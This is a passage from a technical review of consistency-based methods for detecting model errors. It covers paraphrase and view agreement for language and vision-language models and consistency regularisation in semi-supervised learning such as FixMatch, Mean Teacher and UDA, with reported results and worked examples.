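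A correlation across models can also depend on very few of them. Among thirteen frozen designs, Kalita and Singh found that networks with higher consistency scores were more robust to corruption than their clean accuracy predicted. The rank correlation was 0.79, but it fell to 0.19 when they removed one badly trained network and refitted the trend.

Other monitors compare models instead of views. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which gives a network a final layer with random variation. Each random draw acts as a slightly different model that still fits the training data. D3M runs many draws on a batch of familiar images, counts how often each disagrees with the average model, and records the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this on many batches to find the normal range, then raises an alarm when the highest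 rate on a new batch exceeds, for example, 95% of the normal values.

With batches of 50 images, D3M detected the drop in accuracy 74% of the time on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set and 99% of the time on a set of tissue images. Detectron, an older method, detected it 83% and 96% of the time, but D3M does not need the training data once the model is in use. Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records whose contents had changed over several years while the model's accuracy had barely fallen. Monitors that measure how far the data have moved raised frequent alarms on these records, but D3M did not.

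None of the seven methods compared with D3M alters the input, so we cannot tell whether view agreement would have done better or worse. D3M also depends on the inputs changing. If the correct answer for the same input changes instead, for example because a hospital redefines a diagnosis, the models may agree as often as before while their accuracy falls. View agreement would miss this too, since neither the images nor the model's answers would have changed.

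## Does it find the errors of language and vision-language models?

For image classifiers, confidence was usually better than view agreement at detecting errors, and adding view scores to confidence barely changed how well it detected them. This may not hold for models that write their answers, because there are more ways to vary a question than a photograph, and a model that can answer in any words has no fixed list of classes from which to calculate its confidence.

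### Views and confidence when the answer is text

The operator can paraphrase a question, translate it or, if it is multiple choice, reorder its options. The answers to translated questions must all be in one language, so Rosenfeld and colleagues, who translated questions into 11 languages, added a request in each language to answer in English. With reordered options, the operator should compare the text of the chosen option instead of its letter, because a model that picks "Canberra" as option A and then as option C has not changed its answer. For a vision-language model, the operator can alter the picture, the question or both.

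Confidence is harder to define. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. A common score, the mean token log-probability, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. But the score measures how predictable the wording is, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and "The capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.40, the probability that it names Canberra is at least 0.85, but neither wording has a probability above 0.45.

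Resampling can recover the 85%. If the operator samples many answers from the model's unaltered probabilities and groups them by meaning, at least 85% of them should name Canberra. So for generated answers, agreement under resampling is an estimate of confidence. The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence. This needs only one run and no access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

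### A paraphrase check, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to check a model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" The operator has a second model write four paraphrases of the question, then runs the first model on all five versions with sampling switched off. The answers in this example are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
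| Which city is Australia's capital? | The capital is Canberra |
| Name the capital city of Australia. | Sydney |
| Which city serves as the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which lies inland |
| Australia's capital is which city? | It is Sydney |

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The operator turns each answer into a full sentence and asks a third model, for every pair, whether each sentence entails the other. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" passes this test with the second answer and fails it with the third. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, use this two-way test and then calculate the entropy of the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group:

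$$U = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

With three answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

The answers "Canberra, which lies inland" and "Canberra" fail a strict two-way test, as "red fox" and "fox" do. The fourth answer then forms its own group, and the entropy rises to 1.05 even though the model named the same city. Asking for short answers prevents much of this. Another remedy is to use a graded test instead of a yes-or-no one. The preprint *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes scores that average the entailment probability in the two directions, so a partial match counts partly.

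### Early results with paraphrases

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which paraphrasing reveals an error that token probabilities do not. GPT-3 wrongly answered "no" to the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", with a likelihood of 92%. Given four paraphrases of the question, it answered "no" to two and "yes" to two, each time with a likelihood of at least 83%.

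Their score compares the original answer $y_0$ with the answer $y_i$ to each paraphrase. It gives more weight to paraphrases that stay close to the original question:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between two answers and $w_i$ is the similarity between paraphrase *i* and the original question. With equal weights, the Jay-Z answer scores 0.50. The weights reduce the effect of a bad paraphrase. The method checks whether answers have similar wording, not whether one entails the other, so it can miss a contradiction.

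Gao and colleagues tested the method on five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2. It roughly halved the expected calibration error compared with the older methods. To calculate this error, researchers sort answers into bands by score and average the gap between the mean score and the accuracy in each band. A score can have a low calibration error even if it can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, giving every answer a score of 0.7 produces a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

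Besides paraphrasing, the method could raise the sampling temperature, which by itself tended to lower the calibration error. Gao and colleagues credit both changes for the improvement. They chose the settings using 30 labelled examples. They could compare the method with token probabilities only on GPT-3, because the other models did not provide them.

### Paraphrasing against resampling on newer models

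Wang and Zhang tested the method again on four newer models, using 500 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage). They used the original question and four rewrites for paraphrasing, and five answers to the same question for resampling. The table gives each model's AUROC, averaged over the three datasets.

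| Model | Stated confidence, one run | Agreement under resampling | Agreement across paraphrases | Stated confidence, averaged over resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.767 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.825 |

The resampling column shows SelfCheckGPT, which had the highest average of the resampling methods, and the paraphrase column shows Gao and colleagues' method. For stated confidence, the model had to list several possible answers and give a probability for each, as well as for "none of the above". This did better than asking for a single number.

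Paraphrasing the question gave no overall advantage over resampling alone, even though the paraphrasing column combines the two, since the model also answered the paraphrased questions at a high temperature. A second paraphrase method, Inverse-Entropy, compares the similarities among the questions with those among the answers, and averaged 0.756.

Averaged over the four models, paraphrasing did better than SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA (0.803 against 0.782) but worse on CoQA (0.728 against 0.763). It may do worse on CoQA because the questions can use words like "he" or "there" whose meaning depends on earlier turns, so a rewrite can easily change what is being asked. Small differences in these results are unreliable, however. For example, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, which leaves about 25 errors to rank.

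For GPT-5-mini, the stated confidence from one run ranked answers better than either form of agreement, even though both forms needed five runs. For the other three models, stated confidence did much better when Wang and Zhang averaged it over several runs. Averaging confidence over altered images also did better than agreement for image classifiers. The highest average in the benchmark, 0.826, came from SteerConf, which instructs the model to be more or less cautious and combines its average stated confidence with how consistent its answers are. These methods sometimes choose a different final answer, so they don't all rank the same answers.

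Gao and colleagues also proposed averaging the stated confidence over the paraphrases. Wang and Zhang used only the agreement version, so their benchmark doesn't show whether averaging over paraphrases would beat averaging over resamples.

### Blurred pictures and reworded questions

Zhang and colleagues built their check for vision-language models. They blur the picture by increasing amounts, have a language model rephrase the question more and more freely, and pair the two in order, so that the most blurred picture goes with the freest rephrasing. If the entropy of the vision-language model's answers to these pairs exceeds a threshold, the check flags the original answer as a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported.

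Zhang and colleagues report that their check beat the methods they compared it with on ten models and four benchmarks. They measured the share of answers that the check correctly classified as hallucinated or sound, which depends on the threshold and on the model's error rate. If a model hallucinated on 70% of questions, a check that flagged every answer would score 70%. Blurring a picture can also remove the answer to a question, for example by hiding the digits on a price tag, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it keeps the picture's content.

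Rosenfeld and colleagues used milder changes to the picture, such as shifting it by a few pixels or padding its border, along with ten rewordings of each question and the 11 translations. For each kind of view, they measured how often an answer was right when none of the views changed it. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 78.7% of the questions in NaturalBench correctly. The last two columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

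| Views that left the answer unchanged | Stable answers | Stable answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Share of all errors that were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% | 66% | 47% |
| Altered pictures | 71% | 88% | 56% | 40% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% | 66% | 37% |
| Rewordings and altered pictures | 55% | 89% | 66% | 28% |
| All three | 43% | 91% | 69% | 18% |

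With every kind of view, answers that stayed the same were right more often than answers that changed, and altered pictures separated right from wrong answers best. Flagging every answer that changed when the picture was altered would catch about 60% of the errors and flag 29% of all answers. Adding rewordings and translations would catch about 82% of the errors but flag 57% of all answers, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers would be right.

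Rosenfeld and colleagues do not compare these figures with those for an equally large group of answers chosen by confidence, so the table doesn't show that the extra runs were worthwhile. Stability under altered pictures correlated 0.76 with confidence, so the two must flag many of the same answers. Stability under rewording correlated only 0.28, so it might add more information. But it also separated right from wrong answers less well, so the lower correlation could be partly due to noise.

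They also examined whether confidence explains why the same questions tend to be unstable under both altered pictures and changes of language. Confidence accounted for about three quarters of the link, measured as mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. They conclude that stability is more than a reflection of confidence, but this analysis does not test whether either kind of stability predicts errors that confidence misses.

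Their butterfly example does show how a model's confidence can fail to reveal instability. As they shifted the picture by different amounts, the model's probability for its answer made large jumps instead of staying near one half, and a single run at one position would not have shown this.

### Larger models, and predicting one model from others

The same changes also altered the answers of the larger closed models. Shifting the picture changed at least one answer for 19% of 560 NaturalBench pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, about the same as with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Pasting text over the picture affected 92% with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini.

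Pasted text makes a poor view because it pushes the answer in a particular direction. In one test, on questions whose right answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52% when the text was an instruction to answer "No" and rose to 81% when it was an instruction to answer "Yes". A changed answer may therefore show only that the model followed the text.

Running many views on a commercial model is expensive, so Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to predict Gemini's errors from smaller open models. For each question, they recorded whether these models' answers were stable under each kind of change. They then trained a linear classifier on these records for three quarters of the questions to predict whether Gemini was right, and tested it on the rest.

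Gemini answered 82% of the questions correctly, or 820 out of every 1,000. From 1,000 answers, the classifier could pick out about 357, of which 328 (92%) were right. A cut-off on Gemini's own confidence with the same accuracy would accept only about 187 answers. Lowering the cut-off to accept 328 right answers would also let in about 49 wrong ones, compared with 29 for the classifier.

The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from questions with known answers, while Gemini's confidence made no use of them. An operator would need labelled examples of Gemini's successes and failures to build such a classifier. Stability in one small model also only weakly predicts stability in another. Correlations between models in which questions were stable ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 1 would mean that exactly the same questions were stable. A likely reason the method works is that some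 questions are hard for most models. If so, the small models' confidence might predict Gemini's errors as well, with a single run each. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't test this, and they report prediction results only for Gemini.

### Redrawn charts and token probability

Khanbayov and Kurban compared agreement directly with token probability. Their test set, RENDEQ, covers seven kinds of chart, including pie charts, scatter plots and charts with logarithmic axes. To answer the questions, a model has to read a value, compare two values, find the largest or smallest, identify the direction of a trend or do arithmetic. They generated three separate sets of 350 charts, drew each chart in eight styles, and tested three models.

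| Model | Mean token log-probability | Agreement across redrawings | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.771 | 0.864 | +0.094 (0.066 to 0.121) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.867 | 0.858 | −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011) |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.875 | 0.907 | +0.033 (0.013 to 0.053) |

Agreement had a higher AUROC than token probability on two models and tied with it on the third. The two scores also caught partly different errors. Khanbayov and Kurban fitted a combination of the two on labelled charts and tested it on other charts. It raised AUROC over token probability alone by 0.103, 0.027 and 0.053, in the order of the table. For image classifiers, Kalita and Singh had found a gain of only 0.001 from adding the share of kept answers to confidence and margin.

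Which score did better depended on the kind of chart. On charts with a logarithmic axis, agreement reached 0.969 and token probability 0.835. Token probability did better on scatter plots, with 0.903 against 0.804, and on stacked bars. For the other four kinds, the data don't show which score is better. Scatter plots and stacked bars produced most of the cases in which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and a threshold on agreement gives little or no protection against those errors.

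Agreement across redrawings also beat agreement under resampling for each model, by 0.061 to 0.157. The most common answer over eight redrawings was right 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points more often than the most common answer over eight resamples of one drawing. Taking the most common answer over resamples barely changed accuracy compared with a single answer (between −0.8 and +1.3 points).

Redrawing beat resampling and paraphrasing did not, probably because the models' mistakes were of different kinds. Khanbayov and Kurban asked the models separately for the values needed to answer each question, and the models misread at least one value on about 80% of the charts. Cases in which a model read every value correctly but still answered wrongly made up only about 6%. Moving a label or changing the spacing of an axis can correct a misreading, but paraphrasing a question cannot supply a fact the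 model never learned. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and scores, and nobody has checked how reliable the separate questions about values were.

### The fault that reversed the comparison

In the faulty round, when the software drew every chart with one plotting library, token probability detected errors better than agreement did on all three models. The models' errors produced less disagreement, but token probability was unaffected because it needs only one drawing.

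Repeating the experiment did not expose the fault, because all three sets of charts had it. Khanbayov and Kurban corrected an unrelated mistake in how they broke ties, ruled out numerical precision as the cause and confirmed that the model files had not changed, but none of this explained the reversal. After the repair, at least 346 of the 350 charts in each set had drawings from both libraries, and the comparison changed direction on two models.

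Khanbayov and Kurban say they still lack an experiment that holds the library fixed, because too few charts in the repaired sets have all eight drawings from one library. The faulty round was almost exactly that experiment, and in it agreement across the redrawings did worse than both token probability and resampling. This suggests that most of agreement's advantage depends on switching the library. The two libraries may lay out axes and labels differently enough that one is easier to read.

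The charts are synthetic, so the results may not apply to charts from reports or scientific papers. The study also didn't test ordinary alterations such as blurring, so it can't show whether exact redrawing works better than a rougher view. Khanbayov and Kurban made about 18 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests.

### Missing baselines and untested models

Khanbayov and Kurban did not run two standard competitors, semantic entropy and P(True), or the method of Zhang and colleagues. Semantic entropy resamples answers and calculates the entropy of their meanings, as in the Canberra example but without paraphrases. P(True) prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".

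The researchers did include a method that Khan and Fu published in 2024 for selective visual question answering, in which a system declines to answer when its response looks unreliable. The method measures how consistent a model's responses are and needs no access to the model's internals. On the charts, its calibration error was 0.32 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for agreement across redrawings. The researchers had first rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, so these numbers compare the methods only roughly and are little guide to how well each one ranks answers.

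The chart study provides the strongest test against the model's own token probabilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared a trained classifier with Gemini's confidence, and Gao and colleagues had likelihoods only for GPT-3. Wang and Zhang covered only methods that work without token probabilities, so their benchmark doesn't test whether paraphrasing beats token probabilities.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest language models, which Wang and Zhang tested, are all from 2025 and include DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The direct comparisons on vision-language models used even older models.

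## How does semi-supervised learning train with the same agreement?

The checks described so far compare a finished model's answers and leave the model unchanged. In consistency regularisation, developers make the comparison during training and adjust the model whenever two views of an unlabelled input produce different outputs. Like co-training, this is a form of semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. It is useful when labels are hard to obtain. For example, a hospital may have 50,000 scans but only enough of its doctors' time to label 500. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) explain in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that the aim is a more accurate model than the labelled inputs alone would produce.

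Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from their targets. In these methods the loss has two parts:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

For a labelled image, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right class. It is 0 if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The unlabelled part of the loss measures disagreement between views and has weight λ. The methods below differ mainly in this part.

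### The cluster assumption

A model can learn from unlabelled photographs how common different kinds of picture are, but not which animal is a fox. Under the cluster assumption, inputs in the same dense group usually belong to the same class, so the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another, should avoid dense regions of data.

Researchers often illustrate this with "two moons", a set of points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) used a version with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Early in training, the model's decision boundary cut through the crescents, so points in the same crescent got different answers. The disagreement penalty was highest near the boundary, and as training continued the boundary moved into the gap between the crescents.

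The boundary moved into the gap because few points lie there. In a dense region, a boundary separates many points from their own views, and each separated point adds to the loss.

The penalty cannot find the classes by itself, since a model that outputs "fox" for every image incurs no penalty. Only errors on the labelled images count against that solution. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, therefore started the penalty's weight λ at zero and raised it over the first 80 epochs (passes through the training data). When they raised it too quickly, the network got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

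### Steadier targets

Laine and Aila's simpler method, the Π-model, runs the network twice on each image. Each run uses a different random shift or mirroring and switches off a different random set of internal units. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the *C* classes:

$$\ell_{\Pi} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(p_c-\tilde p_c)^2$$

For the brighter view of the fox photograph from the first section, the network gives fox, dog and cat probabilities of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. For the noisy view, it gives 0.40, 0.48 and 0.12. The loss for this pair is 0.05. The brighter view and the one with more contrast nearly match, and their loss is 0.0004. The loss is above zero even when both views have the same top answer, so the network has to match its probabilities across views as well as its labels.

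On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the Π-model reduced the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. But each target comes from a single noisy run of a network that is still learning. Laine and Aila's second method, temporal ensembling, replaces it with a running average of the network's earlier outputs for the same image. If *z* is the latest output and α a number between 0 and 1, then after each epoch

$$Z \leftarrow \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)z$$

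The average starts from zero, so temporal ensembling divides it by 1 − α^*t* after *t* epochs to correct the scale. The method reached an error rate of 12.16% and trained about twice as fast, because it runs the network only once per image in each epoch. But it updates each target only once per epoch, which is slow when the dataset is large.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, average the network's weights instead of its outputs. The network in training is the student. A second copy, the teacher, supplies the targets, and its weights θ′ follow the student's weights θ after every training step:

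$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

With α at 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the last thousand students. The loss is again the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. The benefit was clearest with few labels. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, the error rate was 27.77% for a network that used only the labels, 9.69% for the Π-model and 4.35% for Mean Teacher. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Mean Teacher reduced the Π-model's error only from 13.20% to 12.31%, while a better network design reduced it to 6.28%.

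### Harder views

Other researchers changed the view instead of the target. Random noise rarely pushes an image in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. Miyato and colleagues search for that direction. For an image *x*, virtual adversarial training finds the small perturbation *r*, no longer than ε, that changes the output probabilities most, and then penalises the change:

$$\ell_{\text{VAT}} = \max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r)\big)$$

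The search compares the model only with its own current output, so it needs no label, which is why the perturbation is called "virtual". It starts with a tiny step in a random direction, because the divergence and its slope are both zero at *x*. From there it calculates which way the divergence rises fastest and takes a step of length ε in that direction. One round was enough on various benchmarks, and training took at most three times as much computation as usual.

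With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and no other changes to the images, training with random perturbations gave an error rate of 18.56%, while training with worst-case perturbations gave 14.87%. Adding a penalty for spreading probability over several classes lowered the error rate further.

Virtual adversarial training makes an image harder for the network with a change that people can barely see. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), which uses large, visible changes instead. UDA applies randomly chosen operations to images, such as rotation and colour changes. For text, it uses back-translation, in which one model translates a sentence from English to French and another translates it back, usually producing a paraphrase.

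Their method gets its target from a lightly altered (weak) view of an image and trains the network on a heavily altered (strong) view. It counts an image only if the network's confidence on the weak view exceeds a threshold, which was 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. It also sharpens the target by dividing the logits by 0.4 before the softmax. For the fox photograph, this would raise the probability of "fox" from 0.66 to 0.92. At a threshold of 0.8, however, the photograph would not count, because the threshold applies to the 0.66 before sharpening.

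Xie and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.43% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. With 20 labelled film reviews, their error rate was 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000.

### One FixMatch step

FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) present in a paper of the same name, simplifies this recipe. The weak view is a random mirroring and a shift of up to 12.5%. If the network's confidence on it is at least 0.95, its top answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the network then trains to give that answer on a strong view. Write *q* for the probabilities on the weak view, *ŷ* for the top answer and *p* for the probabilities on the strong view. For *N* unlabelled images,

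$$\ell_{\text{unlabelled}} = \frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\max q_b\ge 0.95]\,\big(-\log p_b(\hat y_b)\big)$$

The next table works through one step on three unlabelled photographs, with invented numbers.

| Photograph | Answer on the weak view | Pseudo-label | Its probability on the strong view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | fox, 0.97 | fox | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fox behind a bush | fox, 0.80 | none | – | 0 |
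| Red dog | fox, 0.99 | fox (wrong) | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average loss over all three images, including the dropped one, is 0.57, and the wrong pseudo-label contributes 70% of it. The wrong pseudo-label also changes the network most, because the slope of −log *p* with respect to the pseudo-label's logit has size 1 − *p*, so the push towards "fox" is 0.7 for the dog photograph and 0.4 for the fox photograph. If the network gave the remaining 0.70 to "dog" on the strong view, this step trains it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A consistency check would have flagged the dog photograph.

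The threshold dropped a correct answer and kept the wrong one because the network assigned the wrong one higher confidence. Sohn and colleagues measured how often wrong pseudo-labels pass the threshold, using a separate training run for each threshold on one CIFAR-10 split with 250 labels. The figures below are from the end of training.

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
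|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Late in training, with a threshold of 0.95, the network trains on 9,813 of every 10,000 images, about 340 of them with the wrong label. The threshold excludes more images early in training, when few answers are confident enough to pass. As the network improves, more pass, so the weight λ can stay constant instead of rising slowly as in the Π-model.

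Both the weak and the strong view are necessary. When Sohn and colleagues used a strong view to produce the pseudo-label, training broke down early. When they instead used a weak view for the prediction trained to match the pseudo-label, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Kalita and Singh's consistency check, by contrast, worked best with the mildest views. The check is useful only if views flip wrong answers more often than right ones, and heavy distortion flips both. Training, however, benefits from right answers that flip under heavy distortion, because the pseudo-label from the weak view corrects them.

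### What the scores are worth

Published scores exaggerate how much unlabelled data helped, because the methods were compared with a weak baseline. Oliver and colleagues rebuilt several of the methods in shared software and used 1,000 trials to tune each of them, as well as a network trained only on the labelled data. The tuned labels-only network had an error of 20.26% on CIFAR-10, and the Π-model reduced this to 16.37%. Laine and Aila had reported a much larger drop, from 34.85% to 12.36%.

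Sohn and colleagues also reran the older methods in the same software as FixMatch, so the results are comparable. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Method | View behind the target | View it trains on | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | strong | 39.1% | 12.7% |
| Π-model | weak | weak | 54.3% | 14.0% |
| Mean Teacher | weak, averaged network | weak | 32.3% | 9.2% |
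| UDA | weak, sharpened | strong | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| FixMatch | weak, pseudo-label | strong | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The network trained on strong views of the labelled images, without the unlabelled ones, did better than the Π-model at both sizes. Strong views therefore help even without consistency training, but they help far more when combined with unlabelled images. With 250 labels, FixMatch made about an eighth as many errors as the labels-only network.

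These are historical results from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a network already trained on millions of images, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Oliver and colleagues made an early comparison between this approach and semi-supervised learning. A network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and then on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, without any unlabelled images, had an error rate of 12.09%. The best semi-supervised method in their study had an error rate of 13.13%.

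*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) finds that vision foundation models can still benefit from unlabelled data but need a method designed for them. Its proposed method combines pseudo-labels from several foundation models and fine-tunes with techniques that train only a small number of weights. A FixMatch score from 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how much unlabelled images would help a foundation model.

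FixMatch is still used. *S5* (2025) uses it to pre-train foundation models for satellite and aerial images, because more complex methods may be too slow on so many large images. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on it to train a classifier that must work on new kinds of image, such as sketches instead of photographs. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (July 2026) uses it as the representative recent method, and tries thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for each task because the choice can substantially affect the result.

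### Why consistency can correct wrong labels

Training on pseudo-labels often produces a model more accurate than the one that supplied them, even without additional ground-truth labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that this must happen under certain conditions. In their setting, a first model labels every unlabelled input once. A second model then learns from those pseudo-labels, with a penalty for giving different outputs on different views of the same input.

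Two inputs count as neighbours if their views overlap, meaning that some altered version of one is also, within a small distance, an altered version of the other. Expansion means that every small group of inputs has many neighbours in its own class. For any group *V* that makes up at most a share *a* of class *i*, the group and its neighbours *N*(*V*) must together make up at least *c* times as much, or else the whole class:

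$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

This resembles the expansion condition for co-training, but here the two views can be highly correlated.

*R* measures input consistency as the share of inputs for which at least one possible view changes the model's answer. If some views change the true class, even a perfect classifier has a small nonzero *R*, denoted μ.

The theorem requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of every class. Groups up to the size of the worst class's error share must expand by a factor greater than 3. Let *c* now be that factor or one divided by the worst error share, whichever is smaller. If the pseudo-labels have an overall error rate of *e*, and the second model makes Wei and colleagues' training loss as small as possible, its error rate is at most

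$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of each class, groups expand by a factor of 6, and views change the true class of 0.1% of inputs. Then *c* is 6, and the error rate falls from 10% to at most 4.2%. The factor must exceed 3 because if *c* were 3, the first term would equal *e* and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

The bound comes from comparing the trained model with a perfect one. Let *D* be the share of inputs on which the second model contradicts the pseudo-labels. Its training loss is

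$$\mathcal L = \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,D + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R - e$$

Wei and colleagues show that, under expansion, this loss is at least as large as the model's true error rate. A perfect classifier contradicts the pseudo-labels exactly where they are wrong, so its *D* is *e*, and its *R* is at most μ. Putting these values into the formula gives an upper bound on its loss. The trained model has the lowest possible loss, so its loss, and therefore its error rate, can't exceed that bound.

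### Scattered errors and whole clusters

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 fox photographs are wrongly pseudo-labelled as dogs. With an expansion factor of 6, those 50 and their neighbours number at least 300, so at least 250 of the neighbours have the right pseudo-label. A consistent model must give neighbours the same label. Labelling the whole group "dog" would contradict at least 250 pseudo-labels, while labelling it "fox" would contradict only 50. Training favours the option with fewer contradictions, so the model learns to answer "fox" even for the 50 photographs with wrong pseudo-labels.

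Now suppose that 100 of the foxes are grey, that no view of a grey fox resembles a view of a red one, and that every grey fox has the pseudo-label "dog". The grey foxes have no neighbours outside their own group, so the group does not expand and the theorem does not apply. A model that labels them all "dog" is perfectly consistent and contradicts none of their pseudo-labels, whereas labelling them "fox" would contradict all 100. Consistency therefore preserves the mistake, however many unlabelled photographs of grey foxes the developer adds.

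Xie and colleagues describe a similar limit in terms of labels. They imagine a graph that links two images if one is a view of the other. If views never change the right answer, a label can spread along the links to every image in the same connected component, but not beyond. A component without a labelled image stays undetermined. If component *i* contains a share $P_i$ of the images and the developer labels *m* at random, the chance that a new image falls in a component without a label is

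$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$$

If grey foxes make up 1% of all images and form one component, a random set of 40 labelled images has a 67% chance of containing no grey foxes, and a set of 250 has an 8% chance. More varied views can help by joining components that milder views leave separate.

The theory simplifies what happens in practice, where training doesn't necessarily find the lowest possible loss and FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels as it goes. Expansion is also hard to verify because it concerns all the images that could exist, and those in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched images generated by the BigGAN network and found correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. This makes expansion plausible for generated images but doesn't establish the size of *c* for any real dataset.

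### Unlabelled images of other classes

The usual benchmarks hide most of the labels in a labelled dataset, so every unlabelled image belongs to one of the model's classes. Oliver and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a developer has a few pictures of each of ten people and adds a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost all of them strangers'. Pseudo-labelling can only assign each of these faces to one of the ten people. In their experiments, performance could "degrade drastically" when the unlabelled data contained a different mix of classes from the labelled data.

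Unlabelled images from outside the classes do not always harm training. Laine and Aila trained a network on all 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, then added 500,000 random small photographs, most of which belonged to none of the classes. The error rate fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Restricting the extra images to matching categories gave 23.79%, so removing the unrelated ones did not help. With so many labels, wrong targets on the extra images probably had little influence. FixMatch also reduced the error rate with only 1,000 labels, from 19.86% to 5.17%, on STL-10, whose 100,000 unlabelled images include some from outside its ten classes.

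One remedy is to filter the unlabelled images. Xie and colleagues run a model trained on the labelled data over a large outside collection and keep the images it assigns to each class with the highest probability. The filter depends on confidence, which can be high even for an image that belongs to none of the classes. *RealMix* (2019) proposes a training method for mismatched data and reports that it still outperformed a network trained only on the labelled images when the unlabelled images differed significantly from them. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) surveys methods for this problem.

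### Rare classes and skewed predictions

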